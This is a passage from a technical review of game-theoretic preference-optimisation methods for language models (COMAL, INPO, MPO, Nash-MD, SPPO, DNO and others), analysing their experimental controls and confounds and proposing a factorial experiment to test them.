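Liu and colleagues ran such experiments for much longer than usual. They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on conversations, then trained it for up to 42 iterations with a pairwise preference model as the oracle. Each iteration used about 10,000 prompts, so six iterations covered the whole prompt set. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The preference model was also used to evaluate the final policies on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

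COMAL and one INPO run were identical for the first 12 iterations, with η = 0.002. COMAL then made its current policy the new reference, while INPO kept the original one. A second INPO run used η = 0.01 throughout.

| COMAL's win rate against | Best checkpoint of each | Last checkpoint of each |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, η = 0.01 | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, η = 0.002 | 51.3% | 56.8% |

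With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so this test does not show that COMAL's best checkpoint was better than INPO's best. COMAL's last checkpoint was clearly better than INPO's, because both INPO runs got worse after five passes over the prompts while COMAL kept improving through the sixth. This evidence suggests that updating the reference made long training more stable, but that stopping INPO at the right time would have achieved most of the benefit.

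COMAL's η also rose from 0.002 to 0.01 when its reference changed. A larger η means smaller steps, so either change could have produced the stability. An INPO run that kept its reference and raised η at iteration 12 would help show which one did. Liu and colleagues also chose when to update COMAL's reference after seeing INPO's progress stall, but they made no such adjustment to INPO.

The latest version of the paper, presented at ICLR 2026, adds two larger models. Training lasted 18 iterations, and COMAL updated its reference policy every six. The paper compares COMAL's last checkpoint with the best checkpoints of iterative IPO and INPO.

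| Starting model | COMAL against iterative IPO | COMAL against INPO | COMAL's η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.2% | 64.2% | 0.002, then 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 56.9% | 57.9% | 0.002 throughout |

The Llama result has a stronger form of the same confound. Both rival methods degraded quickly from the seventh iteration with η = 0.002 and learned too slowly with η = 0.1 throughout. COMAL switched from one value to the other after six iterations, but neither rival was tested with that switch.

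The Qwen2.5-7B runs are the cleanest test of the reference update, because every method kept η at 0.002. INPO always has the starting model in its penalty, iterative IPO replaces its reference every iteration, and COMAL replaces its reference less often. With the training oracle as judge, COMAL beat both, and INPO and iterative IPO were nearly tied. With GPT-4 as judge, COMAL scored 42.2% on AlpacaEval and 63.0% on Arena-Hard, slightly below iterative IPO (42.9% and 64.5%) but above INPO (39.8% and 62.2%). COMAL's advantage over iterative IPO may therefore reflect a better fit to the training oracle.

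That oracle also can't produce cycles. Liu and colleagues built it by averaging the probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models to imitate disagreement among annotators. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the two models' reward differences between y and y′. Then

P(y beats y′) = ½σ(Δ₁) + ½σ(Δ₂),

which is above one half exactly when σ(Δ₁) > 1 − σ(Δ₂) = σ(−Δ₂), and therefore when Δ₁ + Δ₂ > 0. The sum of the two rewards puts all responses in a single order. Unequal weights can create cycles, and Liu and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the experiments used equal weights.

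So for every prompt, the response with the highest total reward is a Condorcet winner, and ordinary multiplicative weights would also converge to it if the steps were small enough. Cycles therefore can't explain COMAL's lead on the two larger models or the collapse of its rivals on Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama's extensive earlier training made it fragile. The collapse also began just as the prompts started to repeat, which points to overfitting, although Qwen2.5-7B saw the same repetition without collapsing. The preference model in the Qwen2-1.5B experiment could in principle be cyclic, but COMAL's best checkpoint had its smallest lead over INPO's there.

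### Other ways to predict the next opponent

COMAL scores responses against the next policy, which takes many small steps to find. Two methods from 2025 predict that policy with less compute.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) first updates the policy against itself to produce a trial policy. It then returns to the starting policy and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy. In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.5 and no penalty, starting from 40% rock and 30% each for paper and scissors, an ordinary step raises the distance from equilibrium from 0.0095 to 0.0125, while an extragradient step lowers it to 0.0074. The steps still have to be small enough, and a smaller η makes them larger. At η = 0.25, the setting in the table at the start of this section, the extragradient step also moves away from equilibrium.

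Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), introduced earlier, avoids the trial step by extrapolating from the last two rounds. It targets the original game with no KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of its average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and that its last policy converges exponentially fast if the Nash policy is unique. The comparison of methods in the EGPO paper lists only average-policy convergence for ONPO.

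The exact bound that Zhang and colleagues state for the average, 4√D/T, can't be right when D is large. Suppose one of two responses always wins but has a starting probability of e^(−100), so D is 100. At ONPO's prescribed step size, each round multiplies that response's odds by e^(0.25). After 200 rounds the odds are still only about e^(−50), so an opponent who gives the better response wins practically every time and the gap is 1, whereas the formula gives 0.2. The number of rounds has to grow with D rather than √D, so even at a rate of 1/T, a language model needs hundreds of rounds.

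Training can be unstable for reasons unrelated to the choice of opponent. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks, where changing one response's probability also changes others. They show that online IPO is equivalent to a simple policy gradient method in which the policy plays itself, and that it converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, training may be unstable. To address this, they add a second penalty that keeps the policy close to its recent versions. The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, implements this penalty using a moving average of earlier parameters. Unlike COMAL, it also keeps the penalty towards the starting model, so it aims for the penalised equilibrium.

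| Method | Opponent used to score responses | Guarantee for the last policy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO, SPPO | Current policy | None |
| INPO | Current policy | Reaches the penalised equilibrium |
| COMAL | Next policy, solved for approximately | Reaches the original equilibrium, at no stated rate |
| EGPO | Trial version of the next policy | Reaches the penalised equilibrium exponentially fast, and a gap of ε in the original game in about 1/ε updates |
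| ONPO | Extrapolation from two rounds | Reaches the original equilibrium exponentially fast, if it is unique |
| Nash Prox | Current policy | Reaches the penalised equilibrium, proved for the version with exact stages |

These guarantees weaken when win rates are noisy. Zhou and colleagues show that, for EGPO, this noise leaves a gap between the policy and equilibrium that grows as the inverse square of the penalty. A weak penalty keeps the two equilibria close together but requires far more accurate win rates. Tiapkin and colleagues add that EGPO's derivation requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical for text.

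All three methods did well in the papers that proposed them. EGPO beat its baselines on simulated games and on language models trained for the same number of epochs, with the true preference function as judge. Nash Prox was competitive on synthetic games and in language model training. ONPO improved on the strongest baseline's AlpacaEval 2.0 score by a relative 21.2% starting from a Mistral model and 9.9% starting from Llama-3-8B. On a baseline score of 40%, a relative gain of 9.9% would be about four percentage points.

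ONPO and INPO both use game-theoretic objectives, as do COMAL and iterative IPO, so comparing the methods within either pair can show which solver works better but can't show that the game was needed. Even a comparison of solvers needs matched controls. ONPO has no KL penalty, so its proper control is INPO with τ = 0. ONPO also fits two policies per round, and an extragradient method samples and trains twice per update, so the control should get the same number of samples and gradient steps. COMAL's language model experiments include DPO, and COMAL beat it 79% of the time on both larger models. But DPO got one pass over the prompts, while COMAL got three, with new responses each time.

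### Attacking a frozen policy

Beating seven rival models, as COMAL did, doesn't establish that a policy is close to equilibrium, since an eighth might beat it. The duality gap depends on the best opponent of all, and the natural way to look for that opponent is to train one:

1. Freeze the policy π.
2. Start the opponent from a copy of π, so that it begins with a win rate of 50%.
3. Train the opponent to beat π, with a fixed number of samples, oracle queries, gradient steps and tuning runs.
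4. Pick the opponent's best checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its win rate on another.

Training an opponent against a frozen policy is easier than self-play, because the win rate against a frozen policy is an ordinary reward and can't cause the opponent to cycle.

If the opponent wins 62% of the time, the duality gap is at least 0.24, apart from sampling error. It may be much larger, because training may have missed a better opponent. A low win rate for the opponent can mean that the policy is strong or that the attack is weak. Equal budgets make the win rates for two methods more comparable, but one policy may still be harder to attack by gradient descent. Researchers should first try the attack on a task with a known preference table. In the previous section's main example, a sound attack on the policy that always gives A should win close to 60% of the time.

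Some attacks, such as best-of-eight sampling from π, require no training. If the oracle always prefers the better response, this attack beats π about 8/9 of the time, which puts the duality gap at 0.78 or more even when preferences are perfectly transitive. Noisy verdicts reduce the figure, but any policy whose responses vary noticeably in quality is far from the equilibrium of the original game. At INPO's τ, each additional unit of KL lowers the opponent's objective by only 0.0017, so adding the KL penalty would barely change the gap. A large gap may therefore just mean that the policy has room to improve, and isn't evidence of cyclic preferences.

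When an opponent beats π, testing both against other policies helps show whether the opponent is simply better or exploits a cycle. An opponent that is simply better should also do better than π against the starting model, earlier checkpoints and other methods' policies. An opponent that exploits a cycle will lose to some policy that π beats. If a game objective protects against exploitation, opponents that exploit cycles should be harder to find for INPO than for iterative DPO at the same distance from the starting model.

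### What to plot over many rounds

Researchers usually measure progress in self-play by checking that the new policy beats the previous one. A multiplicative weights update always passes this check because it shifts probability towards responses that beat the current policy. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the round 8 policy beats the round 7 policy 60% of the time even though it is further from equilibrium.

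Comparing checkpoints that are further apart reveals a cycle. Round 5 beats round 3 in 62% of comparisons, round 8 beats round 5 in 79%, and round 3 beats round 8 in 60%. A useful plot therefore shows every checkpoint's win rate against every other in a grid, with two curves beneath it. One curve shows the success rate of a fixed-budget attack on each checkpoint, and the other shows each checkpoint's win rate against a fixed opponent, as scored by an independent judge.

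| Measurement | Convergence | Cycling | Overfitting to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy against the previous one | Approaches 50% | Stays above 50% | Stays above 50% |
| New policy against much earlier ones | Above 50%, then levels off | Below 50% at some distances | Above 50% |
| Attack's win rate | Falls | Stays high or rises | Often falls slowly |
| Independent judge | Rises, then levels off | Goes up and down | Rises, then falls |

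A decaying learning rate can make a policy look converged, because a policy that has stopped changing also ties with its predecessor. The attack curve shows the difference, since a stalled policy stays easy to beat. Evaluating the average policy as well as the last one also helps detect cycling. If the policies are circling an equilibrium, the attack should do much worse against their average than against the last policy.

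Liu and colleagues plot each checkpoint's response length and its average win rate against a fixed set of policies. In the Qwen2-1.5B experiment, iterative IPO fell behind the other methods after one pass over the prompts while its responses grew rapidly longer, and INPO declined after five passes. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had started to converge or overfit. Convergence alone wouldn't lower a win rate against fixed opponents. The decline also doesn't look like overfitting to the oracle, since the training oracle was also the judge. Overfitting to the repeated prompts, unstable training and cycling all remain possible, and comparing the checkpoints with one another would help distinguish these explanations.

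Evaluating the grid takes little compute compared with training for enough rounds to see a cycle. Eighteen checkpoints make 153 pairs, so 805 prompts require about 123,000 comparisons, or twice that with both response orders. The INPO round estimated earlier uses 220,000. In rock-paper-scissors, one full cycle took eight rounds, and smaller steps would make it longer, so the three rounds in most published experiments could easily end before a cycle became visible.

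## Which controls do other published studies include?

Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) is another method with a convergence proof. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) includes a control that most studies leave out, a training run without self-play, and reports that removing self-play made a small model much less safe. Whether the game objective explains this depends on what else changed in that run.

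### How MPO works

MPO builds on magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm from game theory that pulls every new policy towards a "magnet" policy. Its ideal step maximises

E_π[P(y beats π_t)] − α KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t),

where π_ref is the magnet. Apart from the notation, this is INPO's step, and it leads to the same penalised equilibrium. If η is small enough, each step divides the KL distance to that equilibrium by at least 1 + ηα. To reach the equilibrium of the original game, MPO periodically makes the latest policy the new magnet, as COMAL does. The fast rate applies only within each penalised game. For the original game, Wang and colleagues prove a duality gap that shrinks as 1/√N over N magnet updates, so halving the bound takes four times as many updates. Their language models went through three or four.

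The version they ran on language models also has a different opponent. To save memory, they store one extra model and use it as both the magnet and the opponent. Call it π_old. Until the next update, P(y beats π_old) is an ordinary fixed reward, and exact steps would give

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(c · P(y beats π_old)),

where c starts at zero and rises towards 1/α. This is the multiplicative weights update. At α = 0.25, between the values of 0.2 and 0.3 that Wang and colleagues used, completed phases would reproduce the rock-paper-scissors spiral in the previous section. Their convergence theorem needs the current policy as the opponent, so it doesn't cover the algorithm behind their language-model results.

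The last policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly even in Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. This supports the motivation for MPO, but the game involves no language model and no preferences between responses.

### Training without self-play

Wang and colleagues first tested MPO on safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instructions, then trained it for three rounds with a third of the prompts in each. A 2-billion-parameter preference model served as the oracle. For evaluation, a public model not used in training scored each response, with lower scores for safer ones, and GPT-4o compared the responses with the starting model's.

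| | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost on HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: wins, ties, losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8, 26.5, 21.7 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9, 19.3, 10.8 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5, 10.9, 9.6 |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1, 54.2, 15.7 |

The run without self-play used as many prompts as the three rounds together. It achieved 59% of the full reduction in cost on the first set of prompts and 32% on the second. The GPT-4o percentages are consistent with a set of 83 questions, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 5 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between this run and round 3.

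Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained without self-play overfits to its opponent. They don't specify the setup of this run, but since MPO stores only one extra model, the opponent and the magnet probably both stayed at the starting model. If so, removing self-play also made the penalty stricter throughout training.

Suppose a safe response beats an unsafe one 90% of the time and the starting model gives both equally often. At α = 0.2, each completed phase adds (0.9 − 0.5)/0.2 = 2 to the log-odds of the safe response. With a frozen magnet, training stops after the first increase of 2, and the policy gives the safe response 88% of the time. Three phases with an updated magnet add 6, which raises this to 99.8%. But a frozen opponent and a frozen magnet with α = 0.067 also give 99.8%. With only two responses, changing the opponent makes no difference, and the whole benefit comes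 from letting the policy move further from the starting model.

The results fit this account. Round 1 also trains against the starting model, so the run without self-play resembles round 1 with three times the prompts. The additional prompts lowered the cost by only 0.42 on the first set, and the cost on the second set was 1.48 higher. The policy had apparently improved about as much as it could against that opponent with that penalty. Repeating the run with a weaker penalty would have tested this with little compute. Preference cycles are an unlikely cause, since responses that differ along a single dimension have a natural order.

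### Reference updates and implementation

A second ablation fixed the reference policy throughout training. Wang and colleagues found that this version did significantly worse and took the result as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the penalised equilibrium. But a fixed reference would also limit the policy's improvement if preferences were perfectly transitive, so the result shows that updating the reference helps, and iterative DPO can also update its reference. In a third ablation, they replaced the KL term that limits the size of each step with clipping, which PPO uses for the same purpose, and found that clipping did worse.

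Another variant, MPO-RT, subtracts the penalty for moving away from the magnet from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The two versions are equivalent in theory if the step size is adjusted, but not in practice. On PKU-SafeRLHF, MPO-RT's cost fell to 4.36, then 0.83, then −4.81.

| Change to MPO | Final cost | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.38 | – |
| Self-play removed | −4.18 | 7.20 |
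| Penalty moved into the reward (MPO-RT) | −4.81 | 6.57 |

Rewriting the algorithm reduced performance almost as much as removing self-play did. Wang and colleagues also lowered α from 0.2 to 0.02 for MPO-RT, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rewrite. In theory, a weaker penalty lets the policy move further in each round, but MPO-RT made less progress, probably because its updates were noisier or less effective. A 7-point difference between a game-based method and a separately implemented baseline could therefore have nothing to do with their objectives.

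### MPO's reward-based baselines

Wang and colleagues compared MPO with PPO and iterative DPO on general ability, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model they had fine-tuned on instructions. They trained a reward model for the baselines on the same data as MPO's preference model. The two models scored within 2 points of each other in all four RewardBench categories, whereas those in the INPO study differed by 8.3 points on reasoning.

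On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that combines real user queries with questions from existing tests, MPO clearly outperformed both PPO and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO generally beat PPO, and did better with training pairs chosen from eight samples instead of four. MPO needs only three samples per prompt: one from the policy, one from the opponent and one to reduce noise in the gradient. Its lead over iterative DPO therefore doesn't come from sampling more responses per prompt. However, MPO samples new responses for every batch, while iterative DPO trains on large batches collected in advance.

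The PPO baseline differs from MPO in several ways unrelated to the game-theoretic objective. PPO limits its steps by clipping, and the standard RLHF recipe puts the KL penalty in the reward and keeps the reference fixed. Wang and colleagues tried each of these three choices inside MPO and found that each made it worse. They also ran both baselines mostly with default settings. The study lacks a control that runs MPO's own code with the reward model's score in place of the win rate.

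Four rounds of MPO raised the average score on a second benchmark, the Open LLM Leaderboard, from 33.16 to 33.95. Three quarters of that gain came in the first round, before the opponent had changed.

### Two ways to remove the game

The Nash-MD experiments isolate the opponent's effect more cleanly. They varied the starting model's weight in the method's mixed opponent from 0% (self-play) to 100% (a frozen opponent). These runs trained on text summarisation with the same starting model, preference model, penalty and number of steps. The experiments also included an RLHF baseline trained with a fixed reward model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model than any used in training, judged the summaries.

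| Starting model's weight in the opponent | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against self-play | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 98.3% | – | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 100% (frozen) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

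The two obvious ways of removing the game led to opposite conclusions on the same task. The policy trained against a frozen opponent lost to self-play 79% of the time, which alone would look like strong evidence that the game helps. The RLHF baseline also had no moving opponent, but it tied with self-play, since its 51.1% win rate is within the 2.3-point margin of error of 50%.

The frozen run seems to have failed because it optimised badly. Its objective was the win rate against the starting model, minus a KL penalty. When the team measured this win rate with the preference model used in training, the frozen run scored 93.3% and self-play scored 98.1%. Self-play did better at the frozen run's objective without training on it. The team suspects that the frozen run overfitted to its opponent, but that should have raised its score against that opponent. A better explanation is that an opponent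 that is too easy to beat provides a weak training signal.

MPO's run without self-play probably froze its opponent too, so there is reason to doubt what it shows about the game-theoretic objective. Judging by Nash-MD, a fixed reward would have been a much stronger control.

The team tuned the KL penalty over a range of values for each method and chose 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the game-based runs. The ratio of about six also matches the earlier calculation that reward maximisation needs a penalty several times stronger than the game does.

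Including a small share of the starting model in the opponent seems to help, but how much is uncertain. The run with a 12.5% share beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, and the run with a 25% share only 51.9%. No theory predicts such a drop between neighbouring settings, and it is larger than the sampling error, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. Each setting had only one run, and the 12.5% run is the best of several.

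Self-play's win rate against RLHF depended on the judge. It was 74.1% with the training preference model as the judge and the KL penalty included, but 48.9% with PaLM 2 as the judge. Part of that difference comes from the penalty, but part of self-play's advantage probably came from fitting the preference model it was trained on. PaLM 2's judgments also show no clear cycles among the 14 policies in the full comparison. The few cycles that appear consist of near-ties such as 51% to 49%, although averaging over prompts could hide cycles on individual prompts.

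### SPPO and a stronger version of iterative DPO

The SPPO study kept more components equal than MPO's comparison did. Wu and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the same rule, the win rate on held-out prompts as judged by PairRM, the training oracle. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after each round show where the lead came from; earlier sections gave only the final scores.

| Length-controlled win rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
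|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

After one round, the three methods were within about a point of each other. SPPO's lead then grew largely because the other two got worse. If each method is judged by its best round, SPPO's lead falls from 6.2 points to 4.3 over DPO and from 8.5 to 4.8 over IPO. (Wu and colleagues give IPO's best score as 25.45% in their text, which would reduce the lead over IPO further, but that number isn't in their table.) A moving opponent could matter in later rounds, but a poorly chosen step size or penalty also hurts results most in those rounds.

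Wu and colleagues also evaluated an iterative DPO model that Snorkel AI had trained for three rounds. It used the same starting model and oracle as SPPO, and Wu and colleagues copied Snorkel's split of the prompts into rounds.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 7.51 | 65.7 |
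| Iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues | 22.3 | 23.4 | – | 7.09 | 64.5 |
| Iterative DPO, Snorkel | 26.4 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 7.58 | 66.3 |
| SPPO | 28.5 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 7.59 | 66.4 |

On the first measure, Snorkel's version of iterative DPO scored 4.1 points higher than the in-house version and 2.1 points lower than SPPO. On MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, SPPO and Snorkel's model were practically equal. So most of the gap between SPPO and the in-house baseline could come from how well each team trained its model. However, SPPO beat Snorkel's model by 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, and its answers were a fifth shorter.

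The ranking changes when PairRM is the judge. SPPO and IPO both beat DPO in every round, and IPO beats SPPO in the third. PairRM's preferences define the game that these methods try to solve, so IPO did better than SPPO in that game despite having the lowest AlpacaEval score. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long answers. IPO's final answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163. As with Nash-MD, results in the game differed from results with an independent judge.

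Wu and colleagues also tested how accurately SPPO's win rates must be estimated, by comparing each response with only the best and worst of the five samples instead of all five. After three rounds, the length-controlled score hardly changed, going from 28.5% to 28.3%, while the raw win rate fell from 31.0% to 28.2%. A precise estimate of performance against the current policy therefore doesn't seem essential. But the change also reduced the step size. Each estimate counts a response's tie with itself, so a response that beats all others gets (½ + 4)/5 = 0.9 with five samples and (½ + 1)/2 = 0.75 with two. The target depends on how far the estimate is above one half, so it drops from 0.4 to 0.25.

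PairRM can produce cyclic preferences, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often it does. They also didn't run a DPO or IPO baseline for their stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### DNO's ablations of the training pairs

Every DNO run on language models used the DPO loss, so the ablations varied which training pairs were used and when. For each prompt, the policy wrote five answers, and GPT-4 Turbo, as the "teacher", wrote a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo also scored all six.

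| Run | Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Existing responses from other models | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| SPIN | Teacher always counts as the winner | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| DNO-Restrictive | Only pairs that the teacher won | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| DNO-Lookahead | DNO's pairs from all rounds, shuffled | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| DNO | Any pair with a wide margin | 22.6% | 25.0% |

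DNO-Lookahead is the most informative of these. It restarted from the original model and trained for one pass, in random order, on all the pairs that DNO had collected over three rounds. The length-controlled win rate fell by 4 points, to slightly below that of offline DPO. The pairs came from increasingly good policies, but they lost their value when the model didn't train on them at the right time. This agrees with the earlier experiments on shuffled online data, and the loss was unchanged. On MT-Bench, the shuffled run scored higher than DNO (7.70 versus 7.48), though the DNO paper gives that benchmark less weight because it has only 80 questions.

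DNO, which lets the policy win against the teacher, leads DNO-Restrictive by 5.8 points in the raw scores but by only 1.0 after length correction. In offline training, filtering to the 42,000 pairs with a wide margin gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000 pairs.

Preference cycles couldn't have contributed much to any of these results, because GPT-4 Turbo gave each answer a single score, which put the six answers to a prompt in one order. However, an answer's score could change with the policy. The teacher's answers stayed the same, but their average score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 as the policy's answers scored alongside them improved. An experimenter who wants a reward that doesn't depend on the current policy should therefore have the judge score each answer separately.

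The DNO team concludes that a carefully designed version of iterative DPO can approach a Nash equilibrium. That fits the earlier derivation.

### A logistic game loss for image models

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts INPO to text-to-image diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Its method, Diff.-NPO, keeps INPO's mixture of two reference policies but uses the logistic loss suggested earlier as a way to isolate the link function.

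Calculating the probability of a whole image requires too much compute, so Hu and colleagues instead measure how accurately each model predicts noise added to the winning and losing images. Training rewards the new model for improving its predictions more on the winner than on the loser, relative to the starting model and the previous policy.

Hu and colleagues present Diff.-NPO as a way to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption. But its loss is identical to that of online DPO with a fixed reference when all the weight is on the starting model, and to that of iterative DPO with a moving reference when all the weight is on the previous policy. Hu and colleagues themselves describe the weight as a dial between DPO and self-play. Both Diff.-NPO and iterative DPO respond to win rates against the current policy, as explained earlier.

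The Diff.-NPO paper trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human choices between images, and reports that Diff.-NPO consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods. Diffusion-DPO, the standard method of this kind, was designed for a fixed dataset, so a lead over it includes the benefit of fresh samples. A lead over online DPO on the same schedule would instead measure the value of the mixture of reference policies, since the two losses differ only in the weights on those policies.

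### The controls side by side

The table covers six language-model studies that trained a game-based method alongside DPO or a reward-based baseline, and shows how well each study controlled the comparison. "Same data" means the same starting model, prompts and rules for sampling responses. "Known cycles" means the experimenters knew the true preferences, which were cyclic. "Convergence measured" means they compared the final policy with a known equilibrium or trained an opponent to beat that policy.

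| Study | Same data | Same oracle | Equal tuning | Known cycles | Convergence measured | Several seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Met | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| DNO | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SPPO | Met | Met | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| INPO | Met | Met | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| COMAL | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |
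| MPO | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |

COMAL's partial marks for cycles and convergence are based on its simulated three-response game, and MPO's mark for convergence is based on Kuhn poker. Both studies also trained language models, but on preferences whose equilibrium was unknown.

SPPO gets only a partial mark for tuning because Wu and colleagues used one selection rule for all methods but don't say how many settings they tried for each. Nash-MD also gets a partial mark because its game-based runs had a second setting to search over, the opponent's mixture. The empty column for seeds limits how much the other columns can show, since the unexplained 8-point drop between neighbouring Nash-MD settings is about as large as the leads that several of these studies report.

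## What would a complete experiment look like?

One experiment can test all the main explanations by varying five factors, each with two settings. The opponent is either fixed or the current policy. The loss is logistic or squared, and the reference policy is fixed or updated. The policy trains on its own responses or on responses saved from another run. The oracle uses its full preferences or only their transitive part. Running every combination would take 2⁵ = 32 training runs, but eight are enough to test whether cyclic preferences give a game objective its advantage.

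All eight would start from the same model, such as the Llama-3-8B model in the INPO study, and use 60,000 prompts, as that study did. Splitting the prompts into twelve rounds of 5,000 instead of three rounds of 20,000 would let the opponent change eleven times instead of twice, without requiring more responses or labels. The oracle would be a hybrid model like HRC, with centred vectors so that switching off the cyclic term removes nothing else.

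### A third response for each prompt

In INPO and iterative DPO, the two responses in a training pair are also each other's opponents, so changing the opponent changes the data as well. A third response keeps them apart. For each prompt, one policy supplies two candidates, y and y′, and the opponent supplies a response z. The oracle compares each candidate with z. Let d be 1 if only y wins, −1 if only y′ wins, and 0 if both win or both lose. Averaged over many responses from the opponent,

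average of d = P(y beats the opponent) − P(y′ beats the opponent).

Let g(y, y′) be the difference between the candidates' log-ratios, measured against the reference policy. The squared loss is

(g(y, y′) − d/η)²,

and its best fit is the win-rate gap divided by η, whichever policy wrote the candidates. A policy can therefore train on another run's responses and still have itself as the opponent.

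The logistic loss skips the prompts where d is 0 and applies the DPO loss to the rest, with the only winner as y⁺. Suppose the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model and the candidates beat z with probabilities p and q. The odds that the only winner is y rather than y′ are then

p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)] = e^(R(y) − R(y′)).

The opponent's response no longer appears, so DPO learns the same reward gap against any opponent. With cyclic preferences, the candidate with the higher win rate against the opponent is still more likely to be the only one of the two to win.

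This labelling rule produces many ties when both candidates are much stronger than the opponent. If both score 4 points above the opponent, exactly one of them wins only 3.5% of the time, compared with 50% against an equal opponent. The fixed opponent should therefore be a mixture of policies, from weak to strong, saved during a pilot run. Some of these policies stay competitive throughout training, and because the mixture never changes, the win rate against it is still an ordinary reward.

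### Eight runs out of thirty-two

| Run | Opponent | Loss | Reference | Data | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Current | Squared | Updated | Own | Full |
| Frozen | Fixed | Squared | Updated | Own | Full |
| Game, no cycles | Current | Squared | Updated | Own | Transitive part |
| Frozen, no cycles | Fixed | Squared | Updated | Own | Transitive part |
| Logistic | Current | Logistic | Updated | Own | Full |
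| Anchored | Current | Squared | Fixed | Own | Full |
| Iterative DPO | Current | Logistic | Fixed | Own | Full |
| Borrowed data | Current | Squared | Updated | From iterative DPO | Full |

Here, an updated reference is INPO's mixture of the starting model and the latest policy. Replacing the reference completely each round could make the policy cycle, and the game objective would then look bad because of a problem that a better solver can fix.

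The first four runs matter most. If the game run has a lead, each of the other runs helps test a different possible reason for it.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Game and frozen | A moving opponent | The moving opponent produces fewer ties |
| That difference, with and without cycles | The part of the benefit that needs cycles | The two versions of the oracle differ in noise |
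| Game and logistic | The link function | One loss moves the policy further |
| Game and anchored | Updating the reference | An updated reference lets the policy move further |
| Game and borrowed data | Training on its own responses | The borrowed responses are off-policy, and may also be worse |

The game, logistic, anchored and iterative DPO runs also form a complete two-by-two design, so they show whether the loss and the reference policy interact. A ninth run that trains iterative DPO on the game run's responses would help with the last row by measuring the off-policy disadvantage in the other direction.

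A standard statistical design tests five factors in eight runs and uses all eight to estimate each factor's effect. This would halve the standard error of each estimate compared with taking the difference between two runs. But the design can't distinguish any factor's effect from an interaction between two others, and the hypothesis about cycles concerns an interaction. With a larger budget, a sixteen-run design would be the better choice because it can separate all the single effects and two-factor interactions, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

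Each of the eight runs needs at least three penalty strengths, so that researchers can compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

### What each explanation predicts

Tang and colleagues stated their hypotheses before describing the experiments that tested them. Writing down the expected results as well makes it harder to reinterpret surprising ones afterwards. In the table, the game run has a lead if a specially trained attacker wins less often against its final policy than against the other run's. All comparisons are at equal KL divergence.

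| Cause of the game run's advantage | Game and frozen | Same, without cycles | Game and iterative DPO | Game and borrowed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | Tie | Tie | Tie | Lead |
| Loss or reference policy | Tie | Tie | Lead | Tie |
| Game objective with cyclic preferences | Lead | Tie | Tie or small lead | Tie |
| More informative opponent | Lead | Equal lead | Tie | Tie |
| Stronger effective update | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

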